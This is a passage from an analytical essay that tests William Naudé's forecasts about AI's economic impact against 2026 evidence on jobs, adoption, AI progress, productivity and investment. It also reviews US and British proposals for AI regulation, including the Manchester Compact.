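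David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the many businesses with small custom models cannot. Karpf had raised a related concern in September, pointing out that the man who wanted to pace the race was also the one winning it.

Sacks objects to something very close to what Naudé and Dimitri wanted, which was a higher cost of competing that would leave fewer teams in the race. They disagree about whether safety justifies having a small, protected group of AI companies. Sacks's point about small custom models is a strong objection to a law that covers every developer, but a much weaker one to a law that covers only the most capable models, as Amodei's phrase "frontier AI legislation" implies. VandeHei and Allen add that small models have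 their own risks, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

Britain has proposed an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
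- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first aim addresses the control problem and the last addresses the political problem, almost as Naudé and Dimitri described them. But the plan does not yet include a speed limit or a penalty. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

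By early December the United States had only the voluntary September accord. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Taxes and procurement

No government appears to have adopted Naudé and Dimitri's proposal to tax AI according to how safe it is. None of Amodei's five principles or the four British aims is a tax. The closest equivalent is the power to block training, which works like a 100% tax on an AI that the government considers too dangerous. One advantage over their tax is that the government acts before a company holds a world-dominating technology, rather than afterwards. But officials would still have to judge the danger of a system that nobody has built yet.

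Governments do spend money on AI, but not on orders for new and safer AI, which is what Naudé and Dimitri had in mind. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for defence against dangerous AI. The money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In September, Trump launched America.gov, an entry point to federal services that uses AI that companies already sell.

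## The forecast of limited near-term impact and its record

Naudé's other main claim is about how AI affects jobs and growth before anyone wins the race. In *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (2019), he concluded that neither massive job losses nor a Singularity was "imminent", and he repeated this in the 2021 journal version, *Artificial Intelligence*.

Naudé gave no date for his forecast. "Imminent" and "soon" could mean two years or twenty, so no later event can strictly refute it. But the first version is more than seven years old, which is long enough to test the forecast fairly.

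Naudé became more cautious between the two versions. In the 2019 abstract he called deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, an "unlikely route" to a super-intelligence. In 2021 he wrote only that it "may not be the route". He also added the word "soon" to his statement that AI was unlikely to have utopian or apocalyptic impacts, and ended with a warning based on Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's rule of thumb that people overrate a technology's effects in the short run and underrate them in the long run. The warning makes the forecast harder to test, because both small effects now and large effects later would fit the law.

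IZA, the labour economics institute that published the 2019 paper, lists five findings behind the forecast:

- Estimates of job losses depend on their assumptions.
- Automation affects tasks more than whole jobs.
- New jobs can offset lost ones.
- AI may spread much more slowly than people assume.
- Innovation in AI is slowing down.

The first four have held up fairly well, but the fifth was wrong.

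### Jobs

Estimates of future job losses still vary with their assumptions. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers may need to change occupation, with a range of six million to 16 million depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how this affects demand for labour. In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, Jassem (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt at such an estimate, which sets out three levels of disruption.

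Even estimating how many jobs are already missing requires an assumption about how many there would otherwise have been. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Its researchers estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that the old trend would have added, so more than half of the gap depends on whether that trend was still a good guide. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

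Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, present more detailed evidence, using data from the payroll company ADP. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could automate.

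They find no widespread job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young people is mainly due to firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

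The same study supports Naudé's point about tasks. Employment fell for young workers where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports a similar pattern from a Gallup survey. Frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. An experienced worker may therefore keep most of the job. But a beginner's job may consist largely of tasks that AI does well, which gives firms less reason to hire beginners and can eliminate jobs even if no one is dismissed.

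It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation and state. This risk is typically 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. After controlling for interest rates, the researchers found no significant additional effect on exposed occupations in the period after the release.

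Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Graduates who never find a first job often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so they do not appear in those records. Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, which do include new graduates, and found that the class of 2021 was already entering exposed jobs at lower rates. But the LinkedIn data end in December 2024, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap kept widening until June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Their result also has weaknesses, since the gap shrinks when they allow for education and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

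The rest of the US economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, about six for every white-collar job lost. Naudé's argument depends on automation having created those jobs, which the figures don't show. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, offer some indirect support for that link. In their survey of US executives, the gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Ramírez and colleagues also think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining.

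### Adoption

The figures for AI use depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what counts as use:

- About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, who used Census Bureau data.
- In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries around the same time, 69% of businesses reported using it, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.
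- In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work, up from 40.7% six months earlier, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*.
- Gallup and its partners found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*.

The share of working time is more informative than any of these. In the survey that Nordqvist describes, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours, and it saved 2.2%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), likewise finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

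Naudé was therefore right that firms would be slow to make much use of AI, but his explanation is out of date. In *AI's current hype and hysteria could set the technology back by decades*, Naudé (2019) argued that most firms could not generate enough data to train useful algorithms or afford to hire data analysts. A firm can now rent a model that another company has trained, and its employees can instruct it in ordinary language, but reorganising work around the model is harder.

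Regular use of AI is also growing much faster than the number of people who use it at work. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. If that continues, slow diffusion will soon be a weaker reason to expect small effects.

### The pace of AI progress

In 2019 Naudé thought that machine learning might already have produced its easiest achievements and was showing diminishing returns. Progress has accelerated instead. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to research cited by Frank and colleagues, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Doubling every seven months roughly triples the length in a year, while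 doubling every three months multiplies it by 16.

Costs have fallen too. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. They give the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

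This is the most serious error in the forecast, because it also undermines Naudé's view that larger effects would need a different kind of AI. Today's language models are general-purpose systems built with machine learning. They have not produced a Singularity, but machine learning, the approach he doubted, has advanced much further than he expected.

### Growth and productivity

Faster progress in AI has not yet produced fast economic growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumes that firms import about three-quarters of this, and imports do not add to GDP. In the simulation, the boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% when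 the rise in share prices that came with it is included.

These gains come from spending on AI, not from using it. Furman writes that the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far and attribute most of the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. These findings are clearly consistent with the forecast that no Singularity was near.

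In his 2024 keynote, Naudé relied on a more precise prediction by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average cost saving on those tasks, so his estimate depends on what AI can do. As Wells (2026) notes in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Acemoglu based this pessimistic view on the tasks that the models of 2024 were meant to perform, and those models were much weaker than today's.

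The survey of working time suggests that Acemoglu's ceiling may be too low. If AI saves 2.2% of work hours and labour makes up about 60% of costs, the potential gain is already about 1.3%. AI would exceed the ceiling if workers turned just over half of the saved time into extra output. They may not, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* criticises data based on the assumption that they do. Workers also estimated the savings themselves, and Baslandze and colleagues find that executives perceive larger gains than they can measure. Official statistics cannot yet show whether the ceiling is too low, because a gain of 1% over several years is easy to miss among other changes.

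### The claims of the 2024 keynote

Naudé also said in the keynote that there is no Fourth Industrial Revolution, the World Economic Forum's name for an economic transformation through AI and other new technologies. He based this on the decline in productivity growth since the 1970s. The productivity figures still offer little evidence against his view. However, his chart of British productivity ends in 2012 and his chart of growth in advanced economies ends in 2021, so neither could have shown an effect of generative AI.

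Naudé's claims about the AI business have held up poorly. He thought AI might face another winter. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) shows in *Financing the AI Buildout* that investment has instead risen sharply, with five large technology companies on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

Naudé also wrote that AI's profit potential had been "largely extracted" and that generative AI had perhaps saturated its market. He noted that OpenAI was earning about $3 billion a year. He expected AI companies to turn to war as the one market that might still be very profitable, citing five defence contracts with technology firms, together worth at least $53 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone now exceeds that total. The doubling of near-daily use within months is also hard to reconcile with a saturated market.

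Naudé may still prove right about profit, which is different from revenue. He cited an estimate that AI companies would have to earn $600 billion a year to justify their 2024 investment. They now invest far more, so they need to earn more. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money.

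If Furman is right, a crash would hurt investors more than the wider economy. In his simulation, an end to the data centre boom and the loss of all the gains in AI shares would reduce US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That is far from a recession, though he stresses that this is only one model. A crash could still bring on an AI winter, because AI companies would find it harder to pay for new data centres.

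Energy is a constraint on AI, as Naudé said. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI's expansion depends as much on access to power and suitable sites as on better chips and models. He still projects 183 gigawatts of new US data centre capacity by 2032, and about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. So far, the need for power has made AI's expansion more expensive but has not stopped it.

### When larger effects might come

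Economists disagree about what these small effects mean. Some think institutions change slowly and will keep limiting AI's effect on the economy. Frank and colleagues describe two studies that support this view. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, almost everyone used chatbots, but researchers found no measurable effect on earnings. In an experiment, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

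The other view is that the largest effects are still to come and may arrive quickly. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market lies ahead. Firms often need years to learn how to use a new technology, so small early gains would be expected whether the eventual effects are large or limited.

The two sides disagree most about the automation of AI research, which many employees of the leading companies believe is close. Naudé's argument about slow diffusion is strong when millions of firms have to change how they work, but much weaker here, because only the few companies that build the technology would have to adopt it. They would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and their discoveries would still have to spread through the rest of the economy. But AI itself could improve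 very quickly before the effects appeared in productivity figures.
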